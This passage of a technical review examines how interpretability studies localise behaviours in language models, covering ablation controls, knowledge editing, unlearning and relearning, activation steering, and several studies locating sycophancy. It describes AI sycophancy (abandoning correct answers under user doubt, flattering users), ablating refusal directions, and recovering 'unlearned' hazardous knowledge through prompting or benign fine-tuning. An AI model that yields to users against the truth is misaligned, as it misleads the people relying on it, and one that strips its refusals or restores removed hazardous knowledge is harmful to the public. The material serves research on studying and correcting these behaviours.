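If intervening on a direction changes a behaviour, that alone doesn't show that the behaviour is stored there. Suppose a model's output is abcx, where a, b and c are weights in successive layers and all equal 1. Setting any one of them to zero removes the output, so three ablations would place the same behaviour in three different layers. Now suppose the output is the larger of ax and bx, where a and b both equal 1 and x is positive. Setting a to zero changes nothing, because bx still gives the same output, although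 a stores the behaviour as much as b does. An ablation shows only whether the rest of the model can still produce the behaviour, so it can miss a part that stores the behaviour but isn't necessary for it.

### Damage of the same size

A behaviour may disappear after a deletion because it is fragile, as exact recitation probably is, even if it wasn't stored in the deleted part. The usual control is to delete randomly chosen parts of the same size and see whether the behaviour remains.

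Comparing a targeted intervention with a random one of the same size can overturn a localisation claim. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) perturbed units that a localisation method had picked out, and the model's naming errors resembled those of people with aphasia, a language disorder. Perturbing the same number of randomly chosen units reproduced the patients' overall pattern equally well, so the choice of units did not explain the resemblance. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), by contrast, lesions to the attention key weights of a small Gemma model gave an average score of 0.100 on one group of language symptoms, against 0.008 for random lesions that removed the same proportion of weights.

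A random direction can be "the same size" as a fitted one in several senses. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a random direction from the activations at all 80 layers of a model. The behaviour appeared in 19 and 23 of 50 cases in two test sets, compared with 21 and 23 without ablation, even though most of the generated texts changed. This result is useful, but the random direction matched the fitted one only in length, which was 1 for both. In a 4,096-dimensional space, ablating a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. If the fitted direction contained 5 per cent of it, ablating that direction would remove about 200 times as much.

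A researcher who deletes weight directions could compare the result with deleting a random selection, matched on the number of components, the squared size of the deleted weights or the rise in loss on ordinary text. Matching the rise in loss is the fairest test of Merullo and colleagues' edit, because a random selection would include some high-curvature directions and so do more general damage for the same amount of deleted weight.

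A few random draws may also be too small a sample. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found that the damage from deleting six random layers varied greatly because some draws included critical early layers. Its targeted deletions sometimes did less harm than the random ones, but this reflects the importance of those early layers more than the role of the targeted components.

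An ablation can also disrupt a model by pushing its activations outside their normal range. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) includes two safeguards. After removing a direction, it rescales the activation to its original length. In a separate test, it records the activation's coordinate along the direction at the position where the model is about to answer, ablates the direction, and adds that one number back at every position. The recovery is

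(G_patch − G_ablate) / (G_noop − G_ablate)

where G is the measured preference for refusal and "noop" means no change. If G falls from 2.0 to 0.5 after ablation and returns to 1.7, the recovery is 0.8. Putting everything back would simply recreate the original model, but putting back one number tests whether that number accounts for the lost behaviour.

### Inputs and output formats

The deleted directions may carry something the behaviour needs, such as an input pattern or an answer format, rather than the behaviour itself. If they detected HTML tags, deleting them could stop a model from reciting web pages without removing the pages' content. Researchers can check for this by finding the directions with text in one format and testing the deletion on text in another. Merullo and colleagues partly did this when they tested their edit on historical quotations, and it largely passed.

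This test works only if the directions stay fixed. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studied rewritten questions that caused models to fail, and tried to repair the failures by restoring internal activations. Most of the affected rewrites failed in only one layout, and the researchers recalculated the repair direction for each layout. They distinguish repeated success with recalculated directions from the transfer of one unchanged direction. Similarly, finding one set of directions for sycophancy in multiple-choice questions and another for sycophancy in conversations would not show that both are stored in the same place.

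The same paper tested whether the restored activations merely carried the answer letter. Replacing them with activations from other questions that had the same correct letter produced a weaker repair, so the letter could not account for the whole effect. The paper does not rule out other mechanisms close to the output.

### Layers chosen because the edit worked

Researchers often try many layers and report the best. If someone tries 30 equally important sets of layers and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best set will look about 10 points better than average by chance. Testing that set on new examples, as Merullo and colleagues did, corrects the estimate of how well the edit works. It does not show that the layers store the behaviour, because they were chosen for how well deletion worked.

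One remedy is to fix the layers in advance using other evidence, such as activation ratios. Another is to run the same search on random directions and compare the best curvature edit with the best random edit. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* shows how to revise a hypothesis partway through a study. Its first test found no clear average benefit from restoring a component. The researchers used that result to write a narrower rule, fixed the rule before testing it on different questions, and reported both results. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted its direction separately on two halves of the data. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for random ones, so the fit did not depend much on the choice of examples.

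Studies of memorisation have linked it to quite different layers. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Stoehr and colleagues associated memorised passages with large gradients in the lower layers and with one attention head there, while Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. Merullo and colleagues edited feed-forward blocks about three quarters of the way up the model. The models and methods differ, so some of these findings may be specific to one model. But they could all be right if recitation depends on every one of these parts, as in the abcx example.

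### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact helps to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then copies activations from a run without the noise into a few neighbouring layers. If the right answer becomes likely again, those layers carried information about the fact.

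They then changed the facts with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix. One edit was meant to make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing had found the right place to edit, edits should have worked better in layers with strong tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

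The contrast between these percentages is exaggerated. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects failures in that last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, and these experiments are more informative. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Knowing where tracing had placed the fact was almost no use even for erasure, the task closest to an ablation.

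Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override information from another. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because it is meant to find where activations carry a fact during a run, not where editing the weights will alter the answer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, where a random control had seemed to confirm the location. They selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a steering vector to these heads improved the model's answers more than adding one to 16 random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

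The comparison was unfair, however, because Wang and Veitch had calculated the steering vectors from the same activations they used to select the heads. Heads that distinguished true from false answers poorly therefore also received poor vectors. When they trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training edits to all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that could each match that result, none of which had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

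The selected heads kept a small advantage only in the probabilities the model gave to fixed multiple-choice answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they do not regard this as rigorous evidence. The location made no detectable difference to control over what the model writes.

Later work on editing is more favourable to localisation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons for each fact and reports more successful edits, with fewer side effects on unrelated facts, than earlier methods that relied on causal tracing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesises that edits are harder to circumvent if they target the layers that look up a fact instead of the later layers that extract it for the answer. A finer or different kind of localisation may therefore help where causal tracing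 did not, but neither idea implies that a successful edit proves where the fact was stored.

### Ablation against a known location

Ablation is better evidence of storage than editing, though editing gives more control. A trained edit can write a new behaviour into weights that had nothing to do with the old one, while ablation can only remove something. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) makes this argument for testing localisation by ablation and introduces two benchmarks, one of which has a known correct answer.

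For that benchmark, they took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. They trained a fresh copy of a model on each sentence, changing only a random 1 or 0.1 per cent of the weight vectors in its feed-forward blocks, and then tested how well five localisation methods could find the changed neurons. The best method, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons can be switched off while the model still produces the sentence. With 0.1 per cent of the vectors changed in Pythia-6.9B, the 0.5 per cent of neurons it ranked highest included 82.3 per cent of the changed ones, compared with 0.5 per cent for a random choice.

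The other benchmark used text that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues located the neurons for one passage, switched them off, and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in other memorised ones. The results for Pythia-6.9B, with 0.5 per cent of the neurons in nearly every layer switched off, were:

| Method | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages | Change in perplexity on ordinary text |
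|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 48.7 points | 11.3 points | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points | 0.37 |
| Activation size | 26.8 points | 8.1 points | 0.45 |
| Random neurons | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 |

The random control switched off the same number of neurons but barely changed perplexity, so it did not match the damage done by the targeted ablation. The other memorised passages are a better control, because they are about as fragile as the target and are tested under the same ablation. They lost much less accuracy than the target, so the located neurons were partly specific to it. However, they still lost 14.7 points, which is a large drop, and the passages affected were often related to the target. In GPT2-XL, for example, switching off the neurons for one postal address also damaged recall of other addresses.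 Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method was imprecise or whether the model used shared neurons for similar passages.

They also found that ablating a fixed number of neurons damaged the target passage more when the neurons were spread across the layers of GPT2-XL than when they were concentrated in one layer. The exception was a layer near the input, where ablation harmed all the memorised passages. This suggests that storage is distributed, which is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' claim about a region of the spectrum but harder to reconcile with each passage being stored in a single direction.

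Even a known location has limits, because some of the weights that Chang and colleagues trained may have contributed little to the new sentence. *LACUNA* (2026) develops the approach for testing methods that make models forget. Like Chang and colleagues, it fixes the location before the model sees the data, but it selects individual weights instead of whole neurons. It criticises earlier injection for training only on the new information, without balancing this against general language modelling. *LACUNA* also explains that if researchers took one localisation method's answer as the truth and scored the others against it, they would measure only agreement between methods.

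Chang and colleagues' injection method could be used to test a ranking by curvature, though they did not do this. A researcher could force a model to learn a passage using a few chosen weight directions, estimate the curvature on general text, and check whether those directions have low curvature. This would test the storage claim without an ablation.

### Knowledge that comes back

Removed knowledge often returns when a model trains further, which suggests that the removal was incomplete. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for methods that make models forget, models that had unlearned hazardous biology from research articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data that did not contain the answers. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered "unlearned" knowledge without further training. Adding phrases to the prompt to emphasise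 key words recovered about twice as much of it as repeated sampling did.

Researchers disagree about which new training data restore unlearned knowledge. *BLUR* attributes the effect mainly to the data's topic, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). That paper found that questions in the original format about different people or things restored the forgotten answers, while text about the original people or things in a different format did not. If so, some unlearning methods may mostly suppress a way of answering, as in the format explanation. A test in the original format can then make the removal look more complete than it is.

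If a behaviour returns with further training after a direction is ablated, that does not by itself refute the claim that the behaviour was stored there. Suppose the output is abx, with a = b = 1, and an ablation sets a to zero. The gradient for a is proportional to b, which is still 1, so training can quickly restore a. If the ablation had also set b to zero, both gradients would be zero and training could not restore either weight. The behaviour returns in the first case because a was one of two weights that produced it, and the other was left intact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result in networks built around logical clauses. When fine-tuning on unrelated clauses restored an erased one, nearly all of the relevant change in the weights was parallel to the change that had erased it.

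The speed of relearning may measure how much remains after an edit, but it needs a reference. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies numerical representations of knowledge graphs, gives the same fine-tuning to the edited model and to one retrained without the forgotten facts, and compares the two. For a language model, if recitation rose from 3 to 40 per cent in the edited version and from 0 to 1 per cent in the retrained one, about 36 points of the rise would come from traces the edit did not remove. Retraining a language model takes a lot of compute, so a more practical reference for a curvature edit would be similar passages that the model never saw, tested before and after the same fine-tuning.

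*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) shows that relearning speed also depends on how long the removal lasted. The researchers trained networks on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them on a version with some rules deleted, and then returned to the original. After moderate fine-tuning, the networks relearned most kinds of deleted rule much faster than new networks learned them, but after long fine-tuning they had no such advantage. The simplest rules were an exception, because new networks learned them almost immediately, while the fine-tuned networks first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning therefore does not prove erasure either.

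Merullo and colleagues' ablation leaves most of the network intact, including the parts that recognise the opening of a passage. Fine-tuning the edited model on unrelated text would test whether the deleted components stored the passages or only a connection needed to produce them.

### The steering Hessian

Some researchers intervene on activations instead of weights. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured curvature for this kind of intervention. Activation steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to a model's activations at one layer. The standard vector is the average difference between activations on examples with and without the desired behaviour. Their loss is −log p(y), where y is a first token that signals the behaviour, such as "Actually" at the start of a correction. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives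 of this loss with respect to v, averaged over prompts:

H_steer = ∇²ᵥ E[−log p(y | x, v)]

The weights stay fixed. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the matrix has only 3,584 or 4,096 rows, but Azizi and colleagues estimated just its most extreme eigenvectors.

If a researcher adds v to the output of a weight matrix at the position before the answer, the Gauss-Newton part of H_steer is α²E[JᵀCJ], where J is the derivative of the scores with respect to that output. Apart from the factor α² and the activations at which it is measured, this is K-FAC's gradient covariance G. K-FAC's other factor, the activation covariance A, does not appear because v is the same for every input. A sharp steering direction therefore need not correspond to a high-curvature weight direction. For example, an output direction with an eigenvalue of 9 in G would be sharp for steering, but paired with an input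 direction whose eigenvalue in A is 0.01, it would form a weight component with a curvature of only 0.09.

Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on positive sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. They steered with only the part of the steering vector along the 15 sharpest directions, rescaled to the vector's full length. The token for the unwanted behaviour was then more likely than the token for the wanted one on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the condition. They conclude that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour.

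The control makes it doubtful that sharp directions have a special effect. Random vectors gave reversal rates of 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions, and in 19 of the 36 conditions the rate for sharp directions was no higher than 86 per cent. The measure also does not subtract the unsteered model's preference, so an input counts as reversed even if the model already favoured the unwanted token. The evidence for a special effect is strongest in Llama, where the rates for sycophancy and refusal were 99 to 100 per cent.

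The models' longer outputs suggest that steering disrupts their behaviour more than it reverses it. Steering along the sharp directions made Qwen and Llama refuse 95 to 97 per cent of harmless requests, although the first-token measure had implied less refusal. Steering the opposite way made Llama refuse every harmful request, sometimes by repeating one sentence over and over. A direction that produces refusals when steered either way is poor evidence of where a model stores refusal or compliance, and Azizi and colleagues themselves call these directions noise.

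Their practical result is better supported. Subtracting the sharp part, usually 1 to 5 per cent of the steering vector's squared length, improved the generated text in all 25 conditions they tested. At layer 10 of Qwen, subtracting it raised the refusal rate from 44 to 98 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without steering. For sycophancy in Llama at layer 14, the best setting only restored honesty to the unsteered level, and removing 25 directions made honesty worse than using the steering vector unchanged.

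The sharp directions may also have little to do with any particular behaviour. The Gauss-Newton term does not depend on the target token. When Azizi and colleagues replaced the single target token with a contrast between several tokens, the new sharp directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 with the old ones. Their explanation is that the curvature mostly reflects how later layers amplify a change, whatever the behaviour.

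This makes sharp directions a demanding control. Many studies compare a fitted direction with random ones of equal length. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering towards Chinese made 99.4 per cent of the output Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for random directions. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), models could often report where researchers had injected a concept into their activations, but almost never where they had injected a random vector of equal length. Both results rule out the vector's length as the explanation, but the model may still be more sensitive to the chosen directions than to random ones.

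If 15 of 4,096 directions have a curvature of 1,000 and the rest have a curvature of 1, the curvature along a random direction averages about 4.7. By the quadratic estimate, a step along a random direction then changes the loss about 215 times less than an equal step along one of the 15 sharp directions. A researcher could compensate by making the random step about 15 times longer or, better, by adjusting each step until it changes the model's predictions by the same amount. Comparing the results with steps along sharp directions estimated from unrelated prompts would then test whether the behaviour responds to its own direction or to any direction that the later layers amplify.

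## What is known about where sycophancy is stored

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a paper, workshop submission or forum post that uses K-FAC or Fisher information to find where a language model stores sycophancy, so there are no known similarity scores between sycophancy and recitation. Two studies from earlier sections come closest. Kowal and colleagues used a curvature estimate to find training examples that make a model more sycophantic, and Azizi and colleagues measured curvature with respect to activations while steering models. Neither study compared weight curvature between sycophantic and other inputs.

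Researchers using other methods place sycophancy in a few attention heads, in about 3 per cent of the feed-forward neurons, or in one direction of a single weight matrix.

### Attention heads that respond to doubt

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues studied models that give a correct answer but abandon it when the user objects. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and then expressed mild doubt ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). Gemma abandoned 40.7 per cent of its correct answers and Llama 51.7 per cent.

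The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers based on a direction in the activations, to distinguish replies in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15. Probes on the feed-forward blocks reached 97.3 per cent. Only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers supported accurate probes.

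They then steered the models along each probe's direction and measured the accuracy of the second answer, after the user's objection:

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks, probe direction | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Feed-forward blocks, random direction | 45.1% | 42.0% |
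| Residual stream, probe direction | 46.9% | 39.0% |

The feed-forward probes were accurate, but steering with them worked less well than steering in a random direction, so a direction can predict sycophancy without controlling it.

The evidence for the attention heads is much stronger in Llama than in Gemma. Steering the heads cut the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent, but in Gemma the share fell only from 40.7 to 34.4 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma abandoned 31 correct answers instead of 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would also have corrected about 29 wrong first answers instead of 19, which would account for more than half of its gain in accuracy. Llama's whole gain came from abandoning fewer correct answers.

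Genadi and colleagues also found that the influential heads attend disproportionately to the user's expression of doubt. Steering these heads might therefore stop the model from detecting the doubt, without changing how much doubt affects its answer relative to its stored knowledge.

### Three per cent of the neurons

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in the feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders to rewrite each model's activations as a small number of active features, then trained a probe to predict sycophancy from those features. They translated the probe's weights back into the model's own coordinates and kept the coordinates with the largest weights, about 3 per cent of the total. They then fine-tuned only the model weights attached to those coordinates, using honest replies to prompts that invited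 sycophancy.

The "neurons" that O'Brien and colleagues select are coordinates of the vector entering and leaving a feed-forward block, not the hidden units inside it. Each coordinate affects every hidden unit in the block, so selecting 3 per cent of the coordinates is less targeted than it sounds.

The results for Gemma-2-2B show how often the model chose the answer that matched the user's stated views:

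| Weights trained | Questions about language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 50.2% | 90.4% |
| Coordinates chosen with sparse autoencoders | 50.0% | 79.6% | 50.2% |
| Coordinates chosen with an ordinary probe | 50.3% | 86.4% | 54.0% |
| 48 attention heads | 89.8% | 50.1% | 90.4% |

A model whose answers no longer depended on the user's views would be expected to score 50 per cent, although a model that always chose the same option could also get that score. Sycophancy fell to this level on two sets of questions but rose by 29 points on politics, so the training did not remove a general tendency to agree.

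The two ways of choosing coordinates also gave similar results, even though the probes' largest weights were very different. This resembles Wang and Veitch's finding that random attention heads could control truthfulness about as well as selected ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not use randomly chosen coordinates as a baseline, so their results show that training a small part of the feed-forward blocks can change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour was stored there.

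### One singular direction

The most specific claim comes from two papers by Valentin Noël for 2026 ICML workshops, *Belief Without Justification* and *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*. He studied eleven open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and reports that in ten of them, sycophancy depends on the leading singular direction of one feed-forward weight matrix.

That direction is the rank-one component σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ with the largest singular value, σ₁. Reducing its contribution lowered the models' sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, while amplifying it raised sycophancy on neutral inputs by 18 points. In these tests, the models had to choose between given answers. If there were two options, random answering would give a sycophancy rate of about 50 per cent, so general damage alone could not explain a fall of more than 50 points. The largest falls are therefore better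 evidence of a specific effect than the smallest.

Noël chooses the layer from the weights alone, using a signal-to-noise ratio calculated from each layer's singular values. The eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, had a different spectrum, and he correctly predicted that changing a single layer would fail there. This supports the method, although one model is a small test of whether it can predict exceptions. Like curvature, the ratio depends on the scale of the weights, so exchanging scale between the up and down projections could change the leading singular direction of both.

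Noël's direction is easy to place on the curvature spectrum if K-FAC factors for the matrix are available. The estimated curvature along u₁v₁ᵀ is

(u₁ᵀGu₁)(v₁ᵀAv₁)

With A = diag(4, 1) and G = diag(9, 1) from the earlier example, a direction with u₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₁ = (1, 0) has a curvature of 6.12 × 4 ≈ 24.5. This is closer to the largest eigenvalue, 36, than to the second largest, 9.

Merullo and colleagues suggested that a matrix's leading singular vectors may resemble the leading eigenvectors of A. If so, Noël's direction probably has high curvature on general text, and sycophancy, unlike recitation, would depend on widely used components. Noël's finding that strong compression also affects other abilities is consistent with this. But he also reports that in one model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, which is harder to explain if sycophancy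 depends on widely used components. Nobody has reported the curvature of these directions.

### Why the answers can all be right

These locations could all belong to one computation. Attention heads might carry the user's doubt to the position where the model answers, a feed-forward matrix might turn it into a preference for agreeing, and later layers might turn that preference into words. Intervening at any of these points could reduce sycophancy, just as setting any one weight to zero in the earlier abcx example makes the output zero.

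Interventions at the same point can also differ. Noël's edit succeeded in feed-forward blocks, whereas Genadi and colleagues had little success steering them. If Noël changes σ₁ by a fraction α, the output of the matrix changes by

ασ₁(v₁·x)u₁

where x is the input. Suppose σ₁ is 10, and v₁·x is 3 when the user states an opinion and 0.1 otherwise. Halving σ₁ removes 15 units along u₁ in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A steering vector changes both cases by the same amount, so it could disrupt neutral replies before it is strong enough to prevent sycophantic ones.

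The three studies also measured different behaviours. Genadi and colleagues counted correct answers that a model abandoned under pressure. O'Brien and colleagues found their largest effects on questions about research and philosophy, where a model can match the user's view without giving up a known fact. These behaviours may involve different parts of the model.

Even for one behaviour, the answer can depend on which layer is measured and when. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions to which the user had added an opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is…". The opinion consistently produced sycophancy, but the user's claimed level of expertise made little difference. The paper describes a shift in the preferred answer in the late layers, followed by a deeper divergence in the internal representations. The user's opinion prevented the models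 from developing a preference for the correct answer in the later layers, as they otherwise would have.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies models that reason at length, tracking the relative probability of the correct answer and the user's wrong suggestion after each sentence of reasoning. Sycophancy built up gradually during the reasoning, and the prompt did not determine it in advance. Measuring curvature only at the end of the prompt could therefore miss most of this process.

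*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous submission, trained a Qwen-3 model to be sycophantic and traced the behaviour to the down projection of layer 6. Training a behaviour into a model can create a new location for it, so an ordinary chat model may compute sycophancy elsewhere.

Some claims in these studies are incompatible. If a single matrix were necessary for all sycophancy in a model, it would be surprising if the model could also be sycophantic through a route that avoided that matrix. Testing this would require ablating both locations in one model on the same prompts.

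### Several behaviours under one name

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that interventions could separate sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement from one another. A model can therefore flatter a user's poem without being equally likely to accept the user's false claims. The comparison with genuine agreement is important for curvature studies because sycophantic and genuine agreement can produce the same words, and a measure that cannot distinguish them has located agreement in general rather than sycophancy.

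Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided agreement further by its apparent motive. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral system prompt and with three personas, which agreed out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict, respectively. The researchers use these motives as convenient labels and do not claim that the model has them.

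A classifier that saw only the replies identified their type 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random guessing among the five categories. Jain and colleagues nevertheless consider the outputs highly similar. The classifier correctly identified 72.0 per cent of approval-seeking replies but only 18.7 per cent of conflict-avoiding ones.

Probes on the activations, by contrast, separated the types perfectly from layer 14 onward. Each persona had its own system prompt, however, so a probe could simply detect which prompt the model had read. Jain and colleagues repeated the test without personas, using only situations designed to produce each type, and a probe at layer 18 was still 96.7 per cent accurate. But the researchers acknowledge that the situations also differed, so the model may represent different kinds of pressure without having a different mechanism for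 yielding to each.

Their interventions give better evidence about mechanisms. For each type of sycophancy, they subtracted the neutral prompt's activations from the sycophantic prompt's and found the eight directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. Adding these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86 per cent of the shift towards warmth and 40 per cent of the shift towards conflict avoidance. Removing the directions specific to each type from a sycophantic run had little effect. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the disruption was at most 6.3 per cent of that caused by zeroing the whole layer.

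Zeroing a whole layer is an extreme comparison, so 6.3 per cent of its effect could still be meaningful. But adding the directions was often enough to produce the behaviour, while removing them at one layer did not prevent it. Jain and colleagues infer that the model represents these types redundantly. If so, ablating a direction would understate its contribution.

The types were easiest to separate at layer 18, but removing the directions had the most effect at layer 22 for warmth and layer 26 for conflict avoidance. A researcher who chose the layer with the most accurate probe would therefore have missed the layers where intervening had the most effect. Differences in the predicted tokens appeared after about layer 23 and were greatest around layers 32 and 33.

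A curvature score for "sycophancy" would average over all these behaviours and might describe none of them. Suppose agreement activates the low-curvature band 1.4 times as strongly as neutral chat does, while praise activates it 0.8 times as strongly. An equal mixture would have a ratio of 1.1, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that sycophancy activates the band about as strongly as neutral chat does.

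Fisher overlap has the same problem. Suppose agreement depends on only one weight, and praise and recitation both depend on only a second weight. The overlap with recitation is then 0 for agreement and 1 for praise. If agreement and praise contribute equally to the Fisher matrix of a mixed sycophancy dataset, the dataset's overlap with recitation is √0.5, or about 0.71. That could look like a general resemblance between sycophancy and recitation, even though agreement and recitation depend on different weights.

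Praise and agreement may contribute unequally to the mixed matrix even if the dataset contains the same number of examples of each. If the total Fisher information on the agreement examples is ten times as large, agreement supplies 91 per cent of the matrix. A researcher should therefore score each behaviour separately before combining them. The types that Jain and colleagues studied share a dominant direction, so separating those may matter less than separating agreement from praise.

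### What "Fisher strength" means

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison across models, studied sycophancy and repetition in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. It gave each model a "Universal Fisher Strength", which measures how well the activations separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples. This score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a classification method, and involves no derivatives with respect to the model's weights. It is therefore different from Fisher information, though the two are easy to confuse.

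The score is

G = Δμᵀ D Σ⁻¹ D Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and Σ is the covariance within the groups. D gives more weight to coordinates that behave similarly across models. In one dimension this reduces to

ρ²(μ₁ − μ₀)²/σ²

where ρ is the correlation across models. If the means differ by 2, the standard deviation is 1 and ρ is 0.9, the score is 3.24.

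The two ideas are mathematically connected. If the activations in each group follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, then Σ⁻¹ is the Fisher information about that distribution's mean. But this is information about the mean of the activations, not about the language model's weights. For example, activations could differ greatly between sycophantic and honest replies along a direction that has no effect on any later layer. The discriminant score would be high, but the Fisher information of the weights that write to that direction would be zero. Jain and colleagues' "Fisher ratios" also measure geometric separation.

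Wang and colleagues' sycophancy scores ranged from 5.61 to 10.26, with a mean of 7.82, which puts the two groups about 2.8 standard deviations apart after the adjustment for consistency across models. To calculate the scores, the researchers first trained a sparse classifier to select feed-forward units whose activation predicted sycophancy. It selected 42 to 101 units per model, compared with 20 to 61 for repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy units were concentrated in parts of the middle and later layers.

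They then looked for the main patterns of variation among the selected units. One pattern accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average, and they concluded that sycophancy forms a compact state in the activations. This conclusion is doubtful, because the cosine similarity between the main pattern and the direction the classifier used to recognise sycophancy averaged only 0.06. An average of 66 units were selected, and two unrelated directions in 66 dimensions would have an absolute similarity of about 0.10. The compact pattern may mostly reflect something else that varied between the examples, such as their subject.

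Interventions on these patterns also had modest effects on sycophancy. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the log-odds of sycophancy changed with the strength of the intervention. The rate averaged 0.12 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.47. At the average rate, increasing the strength by one unit would raise a 50 per cent chance of sycophancy to about 53 per cent.

Their main question was whether training changes these patterns or only how the model uses them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less sycophantic with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example replies, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. They then measured how far the patterns overlapped with those of the original model:

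| Training | Intended change | Overlap with original patterns | Preference for sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | More sycophancy | 0.773 | 0.646 |
| Supervised | Less sycophancy | 0.804 | 0.330 |
| DPO | More sycophancy | 0.938 | 0.474 |
| DPO | Less sycophancy | 0.939 | 0.436 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the geometry it already has. However, DPO changed the behaviour much less. The two supervised models differed by 0.32 in their preference for sycophantic replies, and the two DPO models differed by 0.04. After six steps of DPO, the two runs still had identical results, yet their overlap with the original was already down to 0.950. Much of the small shift away from the original may therefore have had nothing to do with sycophancy. A fairer comparison would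 stop each method when it had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

If supervised fine-tuning does move the activation patterns associated with sycophancy, that is another reason to estimate curvature again after fine-tuning.

### A test of the curvature account

A direct test could use the chat version of OLMo-2 7B, to allow comparison with Merullo and colleagues' findings on recitation. Researchers would estimate G and A on neutral chats, sampling labels from the model's own predictions. Because the Fisher matrix does not depend on the recorded answer, the contrast between sycophancy and honesty would have to come from the prompts.

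Each of 1,000 questions would have two possible answers and four versions:

| Version | Example of what the user adds | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Nothing | What the model answers without influence |
| False opinion | "I believe the capital is Sydney." | Sycophantic agreement |
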